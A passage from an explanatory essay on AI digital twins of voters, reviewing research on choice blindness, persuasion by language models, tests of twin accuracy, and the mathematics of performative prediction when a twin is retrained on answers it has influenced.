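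Altering the trait ratings did not change people's overall opinion of the candidates. In New York, participants in the altered group saw as large a gap in competence between Clinton and Trump as the control group did. Online, the altered group's overall preference did not differ significantly either.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the Swedish study with 56 people in Buenos Aires before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they discussed. None of those who had favoured one of the candidates changed their voting intention, although they saw altered totals indicating that they agreed more with the rival. Some said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, and others said the questions did not cover what they really cared about.

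The group's online experiment, which 3,106 people completed, was more like a voter twin. At the end, the website told participants that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to those of the candidate they did not intend to vote for. The researchers added terms such as "machine learning" to make this sound authoritative. Only 5% of the people whose answers the website had altered then changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in the control group, and the difference could be due to chance. The claim was false, and most participants had already caught at least one altered answer, so they had good reason to distrust it. Counting changes of candidate would also miss voters who became slightly less certain.

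These studies suggest that people's views on particular questions are easier to change than their choice of candidate. The 2010 Swedish experiment is the exception. Its participants were choosing between two coalitions, and the questionnaire covered exactly the policies that divided the coalitions, so the false total may have seemed more relevant to their vote. If the pattern holds, a twin would have most influence on the many specific proposals about which voters have no strong opinion, which is where its designers most want to use it.

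### Whether participants believed the altered answers

Low correction rates do not prove that people were fooled, since a participant may notice the switch but say nothing, out of politeness or because it seems part of the experiment. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In two experiments with 64 people in total, they sometimes switched the photograph or face that a participant had chosen for the other one. Pupils widened after a switch whether or not the participant mentioned it, and participants later said they had noticed switches they had not reported.

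Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is mostly a reluctance to speak up. Their study did not involve politics, and participants had five seconds to look at each photograph before speaking, which gave them more chance to notice. Still, the Argentine data show signs of the same reluctance. Even when people left an altered answer in place, they were less confident in it (74 points) than in comparable answers they had actually given (80 points).

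Silent doubt would explain the 22% correction rate in Sweden better than it explains the shifts a week later. By then participants were filling in a new paper questionnaire, and nobody asked them to defend their earlier answers. Some may have wanted to look consistent, but this seems unlikely to account for the whole effect.

The distinction matters less for a voter twin than in psychology. If the operator treats an uncorrected prediction as the voter's answer, a voter who silently disagrees affects the next version of the model in the same way as one who was convinced. Correction rates would then be a better measure than attitude surveys of how far the training data had drifted.

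It would help to know which voters are likely to correct a mistake. In the 2018 experiments, people who did better on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, measured several other traits in 118 people, including political awareness and the desire to be consistent. Of everything they measured, only the extremity of the original answer predicted correction.

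### Language models that take a side

Language models can influence people without making any claim about them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences. These people wrote more in favour of that side, and in a survey straight afterwards their own opinions had moved the same way.

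Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar shifts in two larger experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

These results are relevant to delegates that draft opinions for their voters. A voter who edits a draft is in much the same position as a person who accepts a suggested sentence, and may come to agree with text the model wrote. But a delegate's draft is meant to express the voter's view, so it should shift the voter's opinion only where it misstates that view or reflects the model's own slant.

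Persuasion experiments measure how much models change people's views when they argue openly. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Conversations with the models changed people's views, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Giving it information about the person it was talking to helped much less, adding less than one percentage point to its effect.

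Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for particular candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, talking to a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations before elections in Canada and Poland had effects of around 10 points.

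These experiments do not give a value for influence strength, because the researchers varied arguments, not predictions. They do suggest an upper range for what a twin could do if its operator abused it. The small benefit from personal information is mildly reassuring, because a twin differs from an ordinary chatbot mainly in its detailed knowledge of the voter. But a voter might also trust a twin more than a stranger's chatbot, which the experiments did not test.

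### From false feedback to an honest guess

None of these experiments showed people an AI's genuine prediction of their own political view and then asked for that view again later. The predicted-rating studies included genuine predictions about films, while the Swedish studies misled people about political answers they had already given. Any estimate of the effect of voter twins therefore has to combine evidence from both.

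A twin would probably influence people less than the Swedish experiments did. Participants in those experiments believed they were looking at their own answers and treated them as evidence of what they thought. A twin's prediction is only a guess about what a voter would say, so the voter can reject it without having to explain why they gave a different answer ten minutes earlier. A reasonably good twin is also right most of the time, and the unaltered answers in the experiments suggest that correct statements have little effect.

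On the other hand, a voter can check an altered answer against their memory of the original. A twin is most useful for questions the voter has never considered, where they have no earlier answer to remember. The people who accepted altered answers tended to be less sure of their views, as most voters would be on an unfamiliar question about bus franchising or water charges. These voters might take the prediction as a reasonable starting point, as film viewers apparently do.

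Trust could also increase the effect. Adomavicius and colleagues found that people followed predictions more closely when they thought the system was reliable. If the same is true of politics, a more accurate twin would make fewer errors, but its voter would trust it more and so be more influenced by the errors it did make.

The influence could also be negative for voters who distrust the operator or enjoy proving an app wrong. As with polls, opposite reactions could then cancel out in the average.

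For most voters, the best guess is that influence strength is positive. A reasonable starting value is about 0.1 a week after a voter reads a single prediction, though it could easily be half or double that. A voter who uses a twin for years would see thousands of predictions, and a one-week experiment can't show whether their effects fade separately or add up. Operators could measure this directly by hiding predictions from a random sample of voters.

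## 2018 to 2026: Digital twins of voters are proposed and tested for accuracy

In the Swedish experiments, people shifted their views towards false statements of those views, but hardly at all towards true ones. A twin's influence may therefore depend largely on how often it is wrong. Researchers have measured how often twins are wrong since 2024, in response to a proposal made a few years earlier.

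### Unbundling the party programme

In the TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians* (2018), César Hidalgo, who directs the research group Center for Collective Learning, proposed a digital twin for every voter. Hidalgo described politicians as "packages" full of compromises, and a vote for one doesn't show which parts the voter wanted.

Direct democracy would let people vote on each policy, but there are too many to vote on. In a single two-year term, the US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. Hidalgo argued that newspapers and social media can't solve this problem because people already have more information than they can attend to. In liquid democracy, people pass their votes to someone they trust, who can pass them on again. Hidalgo objected that a few people would still end up deciding for everyone else.

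In *Augmented Democracy*, a page of answers to questions about the talk, Hidalgo cites Madrid as evidence that the real shortage is of attention. The city let residents decide how to spend €30 million, but few proposals received more than a few dozen votes.

Hidalgo proposed using digital twins to let people take part in many more decisions, an idea he called augmented democracy. Users would give their twin questionnaire answers and, if they wished, data on their reading, shopping and social media. They would choose a prediction algorithm from an open market, and the twin would predict their vote on each bill before parliament. They could let it run automatically or have it ask them each time. Hidalgo wanted the first systems to be unofficial and only estimate how much support a bill would have had among their users. He admitted that the technology was not yet good enough to build competent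 twins.

### The Brazilian test

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models had closed that gap. They used data from the Brazilian website described earlier, which randomly paired 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, the left-wing Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the right-wing Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each.

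The researchers fine-tuned six language models on data from half the participants and tested them on the other half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Meta's LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were right about 70% of the time. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, did no better than guessing.

A more demanding comparison was the "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing participants always prefer Lula's policies and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. This is what a politician could infer from a vote for a party. The researchers divided the choices into four groups, by whether the participant was left-wing or conservative and whether the policy was Lula's or Bolsonaro's, and compared each of the six models with the rule in each group. The models beat the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants and Lula's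 policies, the rule was right 71% of the time, while every model was right at least 80% of the time.

When both policies come from the same programme, the bundle rule makes no prediction, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time. This is good evidence for Hidalgo's claim that people have preferences their party choice doesn't reveal, and that a model can predict some of them.

It is weaker evidence that the models captured individual preferences. The researchers tested the models on new people but not on new policies, so the models had already been trained on how half the participants chose among the same 67 policies. A model could beat the bundle rule just by learning which policies were popular with nearly everyone, without distinguishing one left-wing voter from another.

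Some of the models also gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. Before fine-tuning, they always chose whichever policy came first.

### Estimating what the whole group wants

Gudiño and colleagues also tested whether twins could help estimate the preferences of all 267 participants from a small sample. They gave each policy a win rate, the share of its pairings in which participants chose it. Then they measured how closely the win rates in a sample matched those in the full group, using R², the square of the correlation between the two. An R² of 100% means the sample's win rates rise and fall exactly in line with the full group's.

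A random 5% sample contains about 13 people, so each policy appears in only roughly 13 of their choices, and its win rate depends heavily on chance. The sample alone had an R² of about 30%. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the sample and added its predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants, which raised R² to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised R² by 7 to 10 percentage points.

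A model can't learn much about 254 people from 13 others, so most of the improvement at 5% probably came from what the model had already learned about public opinion in its general training. Leaving out some profile details, such as education, made little difference. The improvement was even larger when the model was given a person's own earlier choices and predicted more of that person's choices, which is closer to what a voter twin would do.

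These results apply to 267 volunteers on a website, not to Brazilians in general. All six models predicted left-wing participants better than centrists or conservatives, and people with a college education better than people without one. The difference between political groups remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so the larger number of left-wing participants does not explain it. In the thesis that reprints the study as its first chapter, Gudiño-Rosero repeats the study's conclusion that language models are "not ready for deployment" in a complete system of augmented democracy.

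### What 500 answers add

The Brazilian twins had only a short profile of each person, and two early studies suggested that a richer record would have made them much better. One group built twins from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 Americans, and another from more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. People don't always repeat their own answers when asked again, so both groups divided the twins' accuracy by the people's own consistency, which gave 85% and 88%.

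Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the second set of twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from politics and privacy to luxury goods, asked the twins the same questions, and compared their answers on 164 outcomes. They also ran the same language model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with no personal information.

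Their accuracy score is 1 when the twin's answer matches the person's, and it falls as the two answers get further apart. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
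|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The digital twins had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model that knew nothing about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Using people's answers to nearly two and a half hours of questions improved accuracy by only 0.014, and most of that improvement came from the demographic facts.

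The extra answers did help the twins rank people. Suppose two people with the same demographic profile rate something 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while the full twins predict 3 and 5. Both methods miss by one point each time, but only the full twins show which person gave the higher rating. But a correlation of about 0.2 is weak, and it was even lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others.

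The twins varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the person it represented. If voters move towards their twins' errors, this pattern is more worrying than random error, because it would pull many people towards the same default answers instead of in different directions.

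As in Brazil, the twins were more accurate for people with more education. They were also more accurate for people with higher incomes and moderate political views. In Brazil, however, centrists were harder to predict than left-wing participants, so the political pattern may depend on the country, the questions or the model.

Better language models did not make better twins among those Peng and colleagues tried, though models have improved a great deal since these tests and newer ones may do better. Their main results used GPT-4.1, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro did better overall. A model can be excellent at reasoning and still lack the information it needs to predict one person's view of hiring algorithms. Greater ability even hurt in some ways, since the twins answered factual questions correctly where the people they simulated did not.

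### Judging a delegate by the result

Jarrett and colleagues require only that a representative lead the group to an equivalent outcome. To measure equivalence, they compare the payoffs participants can expect (how good the outcome is in their own eyes) when a person takes part and when the model takes that person's place. They use the largest difference across all the decision procedures under consideration.

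The researchers tested this with records from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticism in a person's place, then checked how the final statement changed. No participant or question in the test had appeared in training.

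When fine-tuned models replaced one participant or even the whole group, the estimated payoffs fell little or not at all. Models without fine-tuning did significantly worse. A person's opinions and criticisms on other questions improved the models' predictions much more than demographic facts did, and adding demographic facts to those texts made almost no difference.

The task was easier than a voter twin's, though, because the model could read what the person had just written about the question and had to apply that opinion to a draft, whereas a twin usually has to predict the opinion itself. The payoffs were also estimates from another language model, and Jarrett and colleagues say human approval would be a firmer test. They trained their representatives for simulation and do not advocate using them to replace people in real decisions.

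Outcome-based tests can also pass inaccurate models. The mediator tended to ignore criticisms that were out of line with the rest, so replacing one person with a poor model often changed little. In a national referendum, one vote almost never changes the result, so a twin that voted at random would pass the test nearly every time. The test makes more sense when models replace everyone at once, because their mistakes can then add up.

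The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs large international surveys about AI, tests predictions about groups. In *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model receives a demographic profile, such as young urban women in the United States, and that group's real answers to some survey questions. It must predict what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question. CIP wants to know whether the predictions are accurate, improve with more information, and are equally good for different populations. It introduced the framework as a pilot, without scores for any model.

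Such a test can show whether a model stereotypes a community, but not whether it accurately predicts any one member's views. If half of a group supports a policy, a model that predicts 50% support is exactly right about the group, but its prediction doesn't identify the supporters. That may be enough for a government that wants to anticipate public reaction, but a voter choosing a delegate needs accurate predictions of their own views.

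A voter also needs to know how accurate a twin is on questions other than those it learned from. The polling company Gallup and the start-up Simile, which build simulated survey respondents from interviews, plan to measure how much accuracy falls as questions become less related to the interview topics. This matters for augmented democracy because twins would have to vote on bills about subjects their voters had never mentioned.

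### Is an imperfect twin better than none?

For most decisions, the realistic alternative to a voter twin is that the citizen has no say. Critics tend to compare twins with a citizen who studies every proposal and votes on it, but hardly anyone does this. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in a book excerpt in AI Frontiers that AI proxies could give people far more detailed control. A ballot measure today offers a yes-or-no choice on a fixed text, so a popular idea can fail because of its wording, and its supporters may wait years to try again. Drafters could use proxies to test many versions of a proposal and find one with broad support.

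Even an ordinary chatbot may help voters. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) reports a test in which Google's Gemini recommended a party to each of 6,022 people from a German election survey, using their policy views and priorities. The recommended parties matched those views reasonably well. Germans can already get such advice from specialised websites, but these mostly attract people who follow politics and often know which party suits them. A chatbot that people already use for other things might reach the rest. It would still only help them choose between parties, each offering a bundle of policies, and in the test Gemini was given people's policy views and did not have to predict them.

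Schneier and Sanders also argue that equal access to proxies could give poorer and less motivated people, who vote less, a more equal say. This could work even if the proxies make mistakes. Suppose 55% of non-voters support a proposal, and their twins are right 70% of the time about supporters and opponents alike. The twins would then record 52% support, which is a smaller majority but still a majority, and the non-voters would have some influence where they previously had none.

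The calculation changes if twins are better at predicting one side. If they are right about 60% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents, they record only 42% support, and the proposal fails even though most voters support it. Adding more voters would not help, because errors in one direction don't cancel out. The tests give some reason to expect this problem. The Brazilian models were better at predicting the left, and the twins that Peng and colleagues tested were more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare than the people they modeled. Twins were also less accurate for people with less education, who are among those the argument from equality is meant to help.

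The case for digital twins is strongest when they advise voters or explore versions of a proposal, and people still make the decision. It is weaker for twins that vote automatically, at least until operators can show that the twins' errors don't favour one side.

### Tested on people who never met their twins

In every test that compared predictions with people's answers, the researchers kept some answers or people out of the model's training data and checked the predictions against what those people had said. Nobody saw a prediction before answering, so the scores measure how well a twin matches unaided answers. An operator should want to know this before launch, and the scores are also a valuable baseline for later comparisons.

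But twins with the same score could have very different effects. If two apps used the same model, but only one showed voters the percentage behind each prediction, both would score the same in a test on held-back answers. The app that left out the percentage might influence voters far more.

In Hidalgo's design, users see their twin's predictions and correct the wrong ones, and the corrections become new training data. The design depends on this step, which these tests leave out. Schneier and Sanders likewise expect a proxy to check its guesses with the voter and learn from the replies how often it needs to ask. Both plans assume that people will notice mistakes and bother to fix them. In the 2018 Swedish experiments, participants corrected only about half of the answers that researchers had altered.

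Voters might catch more or fewer mistakes in an honest prediction, but the same rate shows how an operator's accuracy figures could be inflated. Suppose a twin correctly predicts 75% of a voter's unaided answers. If the voter corrects half of its mistakes and lets the others stand, the operator's records will show an accuracy of 87.5%, even though the model has not improved since the test.

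## 2020: What repeated retraining does to a twin and its voter

When an operator retrains a twin on answers that the previous version influenced, each version affects the data used to train the next. *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, then at the University of California, Berkeley, proves that repeated retraining eventually stabilizes the model if people's answers respond weakly enough to it. But a stable twin's answers can still differ from what its voter would have said unaided.

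### From one forecast to a model

Perdomo and colleagues replaced Simon's single forecast with a model that makes a separate prediction for each person or question. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The twin in the earlier example has one parameter, θ, while a large language model has billions.

The distribution map is the rule that links each model the operator could deploy to the answers voters would then give. If the twin uses θ, the example voter approves an expansion of public services with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ, and a cut with probability 0.5 − μ − εθ. Here μ is the voter's own lean, 0.2, and ε is the influence strength, also 0.2.

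In general, ε is the largest change in people's answers per unit of change in the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in answers with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For yes-or-no answers, this is the difference between the two approval rates, so a change from 70% to 74% is a distance of 0.04.

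In the basic map, people react to each model as if it were the first one anybody had used, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. If the operator withdrew the twin, the example voter would immediately return to approving 70% of expansions. Real opinions probably change more slowly, and later versions of the theory allow for this.

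Repeated retraining means putting a model into use, collecting answers, fitting the next model to those answers alone, and starting again. A stable point is a model that this process leaves unchanged. It needn't be the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest error on the answers it brings about. An operator can check for stability by fitting a new model to answers collected while the current one is in use, then testing whether the new model predicts those answers any better.

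### The example voter, version by version

As before, the first version of the twin predicts 70%, and the voter then approves 74% of expansions. The second version, with a θ of 0.24, predicts 74% and raises approval to 74.8%, and so on. The table shows the results for expansions. The results for cuts mirror these, with the same errors.

| Version of the twin | Predicted approval | Approval once in use | Squared error on answers given | Squared error on unaided answers |
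|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 | 0.2100 |
| After one retraining | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 | 0.2116 |
| After two retrainings | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.1877 | 0.2123 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |

Each retraining raises θ by a fifth as much as the one before. θ therefore approaches the sum μ + εμ + ε²μ + …, which equals μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25. At that value, the twin predicts 75% approval and the voter approves at the same rate, so retraining no longer changes θ.

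In the operator's records, squared error falls from 0.21 without influence to 0.1875, although the twin has learned nothing new about the voter's unaided views. About 70% of the fall happens as soon as the first version goes into use, before any retraining.

The result depends heavily on ε. If ε were 0.1, the Swedish experiments' rough estimate for a single prediction, approval would settle at about 72%. At 0.4, it would settle at 83%. At 0.6, the voter would end up approving every expansion and rejecting every cut, and the twin's predictions would always be correct.

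### The convergence theorem

The operator fits the model by minimising a measure of error called the loss. By the theorem, if the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

Strong convexity means that a graph of the loss against the parameters is a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere, so there is one best fit and the loss rises quickly on either side of it. Smoothness means that the slope of the bowl changes by at most β for each unit of change in the answers or parameters, so slightly different answers change the slope only slightly. The condition on ε limits how much changing the model changes the answers.

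The example uses squared error, so γ and β are both 2 and the limit on ε is 1. Retraining settles as long as raising a prediction by one point moves the voter by less than one point.

The proof compares two models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the answers people give while θ is in use, and define G(φ) the same way for φ. The two sets of answers differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ.

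At G(φ), the average loss on φ's answers has a slope of zero, because G(φ) is the bottom of that bowl. Replacing φ's answers with θ's changes the slope there by at most β times the difference between the answers, which is at most εβ times the distance between θ and φ. But on θ's answers, strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom, G(θ). A point with such a small slope must therefore be near the bottom. This gives

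distance between G(θ) and G(φ) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and φ.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings two different models closer together. In the example, twins with θ of 0.1 and 0.3 lead to approval rates of 72% and 76%, so retraining moves them to 0.22 and 0.26 and shrinks the gap from 0.2 to 0.04. There can't be two stable points, because retraining would leave both unchanged instead of bringing them closer. Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about such shrinking maps, guarantees that exactly one stable point exists and that repeated retraining converges to it.

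Unlike Simon's argument, this theorem also gives a method for finding the stable point, which the operator can use without knowing the distribution map. But the theorem's condition only limits how strongly each change in the twin moves the voter. It doesn't limit how far the voter ends up from their unaided view. An influence strength of 0.6 satisfies the condition comfortably, even though the example voter then loses all independence from the twin.

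Convergence can also be slow. With an ε of 0.2, three retrainings remove more than 98% of the initial gap. If each round instead left 90% of the gap, removing that much would take 38 retrainings, or over three years at one a month. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the number of rounds grows without limit as εβ/γ approaches 1.

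### Few answers and many parameters

These calculations assume that the operator knows the voter's approval rate exactly. With a limited number of answers, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that retraining is very likely to get close to the stable point and stay close. Their proof also requires that there are enough answers and that influence is about half as strong.

For a single voter, that neighbourhood could be large. If a voter who approves 75% of expansions answers 20 questions between retrainings, chance alone will typically move the observed approval rate by about ten percentage points. That would hide the example's five-point change in one person's record, so an operator could detect it only by pooling many voters.

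Twins built on language models raise another problem, because their loss isn't convex in their weights. Many different weights can fit the same data about equally well. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this by measuring the model's influence through its predictions. Voters react to what appears on the screen, not to the weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions even when it isn't in the weights.

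With this change, they prove that retraining a neural network converges to one set of predictions, or at least to a small neighbourhood of one. The proof requires a stricter limit on how people respond. For instance, an answer that is possible under one model must be possible under all of them. The proof also assumes that each retraining finds the best available fit, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. So the theorem is only a reasonable guide to voter twins built on language models.

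### When retraining does not settle

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In their example of excessive influence, people answer with the number 1 + εθ and the operator minimises squared error. If ε is 1, each retraining raises θ by 1 and there is no stable point. If ε is 2, θ goes from 0 to 1, 3, 7 and so on.

A voter's approval rate can't grow without limit like this, because it can't exceed 100%. If ε were 1 for the example voter, the twin's θ would go from 0.2 to 0.4 and then settle at 0.5, the end of the scale, where the voter approves every expansion.

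Retraining can also fail under very weak influence if the loss is not strongly convex. Suppose an operator minimises absolute error, the distance between the prediction and the outcome. For yes-or-no answers, the best prediction is then 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the approval rate. Suppose also that the voter is slightly contrary, approving 49% of proposals when the twin predicts 100% and 51% when it predicts 0%. The twin then switches to the opposite extreme after every retraining. It would settle at 50% if the operator minimised squared error instead.

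The loss is not smooth if it has a kink, where its slope changes abruptly. A tiny change in the answers can then shift the best fit a lot, and Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where it jumps back and forth forever.

The distribution map may also have a jump. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common wherever institutions act on a cut-off. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and graduation rates jump there. An app that displays "you would approve" above 50% and "you would reject" below it creates a similar cut-off.

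These failures do not always happen. In a simulation with data on about 18,000 loan applicants, Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model and never settled when they responded very strongly. Only the weakest response they tried met the theorem's condition, so retraining can settle even when the theorem does not guarantee it.

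Farina and Perdomo show that a random mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. The operator keeps every version and picks one at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the answers the mixture brings about. With squared error, the operator can approach a stable mixture by fitting each new version to all the answers collected so far, not just the latest. The result holds however people respond to predictions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes how to find a stable mixture while deploying only a few models.

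A mixture makes more sense for a website's recommendations than for a delegate, because few voters would want their vote on a bill to depend on which version of their twin the operator randomly drew that day.

Once influence passes the limit, a single stable model can be very hard to find, even if one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even with squared error and answers that respond linearly. The difficulty comes from many parameters affecting one another. For a twin with one parameter, an operator who knew the distribution map could try every value.

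### A stable twin that matches the voter, and one that does not

The example voter moves even when the twin is right, whereas the Swedish results suggested that people move only towards the exact figure they see. If a voter would approve 70% of expansions unaided and moves a fifth of the way towards the twin's prediction, a twin that predicts 70% is already stable, and the voter stays at 70%.

Under this rule, retraining also corrects a bad start. A twin that began by predicting 90% would raise approval to 74%. The next version would predict 74%, which would bring approval to 70.8%, and the version after that would bring it to about 70.2%. The influence strength is 0.2 under both rules, and the twin settles equally fast, but it settles at the voter's unaided view under this rule and five points away from it under the other. The way an app presents its predictions could therefore matter as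 much as how strongly voters respond to them.

This encouraging result depends on the twin being detailed enough to describe the voter. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the convergence theorem holds even if none of the available models is correct. Suppose a voter would approve 90% of library expansions and 50% of road expansions, and the two come up equally often, but the twin can't tell them apart and predicts 70% for both. If the voter moves a fifth of the way towards that prediction, they approve 86% of library expansions and 54% of road expansions.

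The average is still 70%, so retraining leaves the twin unchanged, and its squared error is still 0.21. The operator could not tell from either figure that the voter now distinguishes less between libraries and roads. This worry is realistic because the twins that Peng and colleagues tested gave less varied answers than the people they represented.

### Two stable points

The theorem guarantees only one stable point because it keeps influence weak. With stronger influence there can be several, as in the invented election with three correct forecasts. The following curve is also invented, and no experiment has measured one like it for a real voter. If the twin predicts approval with probability p, let the voter approve with probability

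R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

This voter has no lean toward approval or rejection, so they approve half of proposals when the twin predicts 50%, and the curve is symmetric around that point. A confident prediction usually persuades them, but they go against it at least one time in ten.

The twin's first prediction determines whether this voter ends up as a firm supporter or a firm opponent. Suppose the first version predicts that the voter will approve 55% of proposals. The voter then approves about 58%, so the next version predicts 58%. Further retraining raises the prediction to 62%, 69%, 76%, 83% and 87%, and it settles near 89%. If the first version predicts 45% instead, the predictions fall to 42%, 38% and 31%, and eventually settle near 11%.

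A prediction of exactly 50% would also be stable, but retraining would enlarge any small error, because near 50% each additional percentage point in the prediction moves the voter by 1.6 points. Near 89% and 11%, each additional point moves the voter by only a quarter of a point, so retraining shrinks errors.

Chance could easily cause the initial error. If the operator first asks this voter 20 questions without showing any predictions, and the voter's unaided approval rate is also 50%, there is an 18% chance that they approve exactly ten. Approving 11 would start them moving toward 89%, and approving nine toward 11%. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a learner with a mistaken model can end up in either of two self-confirming states, and calculates the probability of each.

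But the initial error might not be random. If first guesses lean towards the language model's defaults, as the twins' answers did in the tests by Peng and colleagues, thousands of undecided voters could settle on the same side of a question. The operator could not detect this from its accuracy figures, because squared error would fall from 0.25 to about 0.10 whichever side the voters settled on.

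For there to be two stable points, the voter would have to move by more than a point for each one-point change in the prediction, over at least part of the range. The Swedish experiments suggest that voters move about a tenth of that after a week, so a twin that showed voters the percentage it actually predicted would probably not have two stable points.

A delegate could have two stable points without persuading anyone. Suppose a voter would approve 60% of proposals but reviews only a random half of the delegate's drafts, and the operator counts the rest as the voter's own answers. The delegate always drafts the answer it predicts is more likely. If it starts out predicting more than 50% approval, it drafts only approvals, and the record shows 80% approval, from all the unreviewed drafts and 60% of the reviewed ones. If it starts below 50%, it drafts only rejections, and the record shows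 30%. Retraining on either record produces the same record again, even though the voter's mind hasn't changed.

This delegate has two stable points because its drafts jump from rejection to approval at 50%. If it drafted approvals at the rate it predicted them, such as 60% of the time for a 60% prediction, the jump would disappear and retraining would bring the record to the voter's real rate of 60%. But the delegate would then cast some votes that it predicted the voter would disagree with.

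### Holding the twin back

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proposes regularisation, which here means penalising confident predictions when the operator fits the twin. A prediction then moves away from 50% only if this reduces error by enough to outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of strength δ, the example twin settles at μ/(1 + δ − ε) instead of μ/(1 − ε). If δ equals ε, it settles at μ and predicts 70%, the voter's unaided rate, although the voter still approves 74% while the twin is in use.

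The operator has to know ε to choose that penalty. But Hardt proves that an operator who doesn't know ε can still make retraining converge with a large enough penalty, however strong positive influence is, if people's answers contain any part that doesn't depend on the model. Hardt also proves that the twin still ranks proposals in the order this independent part would give, although its percentages are wrong.

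The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if influence is equally strong on every question. Suppose a voter has a 60% chance of approving a library plan and a 58% chance of approving a bus plan. If the twin has no influence on the first and an influence strength of 0.4 on the second, the stable predictions without a penalty are 60% and 63%, and the bus plan moves ahead. Influence could well vary in this way, since people in the Swedish experiments were more likely to accept altered answers when they were less sure of their views. A twin might systematically exaggerate a voter's support for the proposals the voter had thought about least.

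Anagnostides and colleagues warn that heavy regularisation can eliminate the meaningful stable points. In the example with stable points near 89% and 11%, any δ above 0.6 removes both and leaves only 50%. This protects the undecided voter, but the same penalty would make the twin understate the views of people with firm opinions.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

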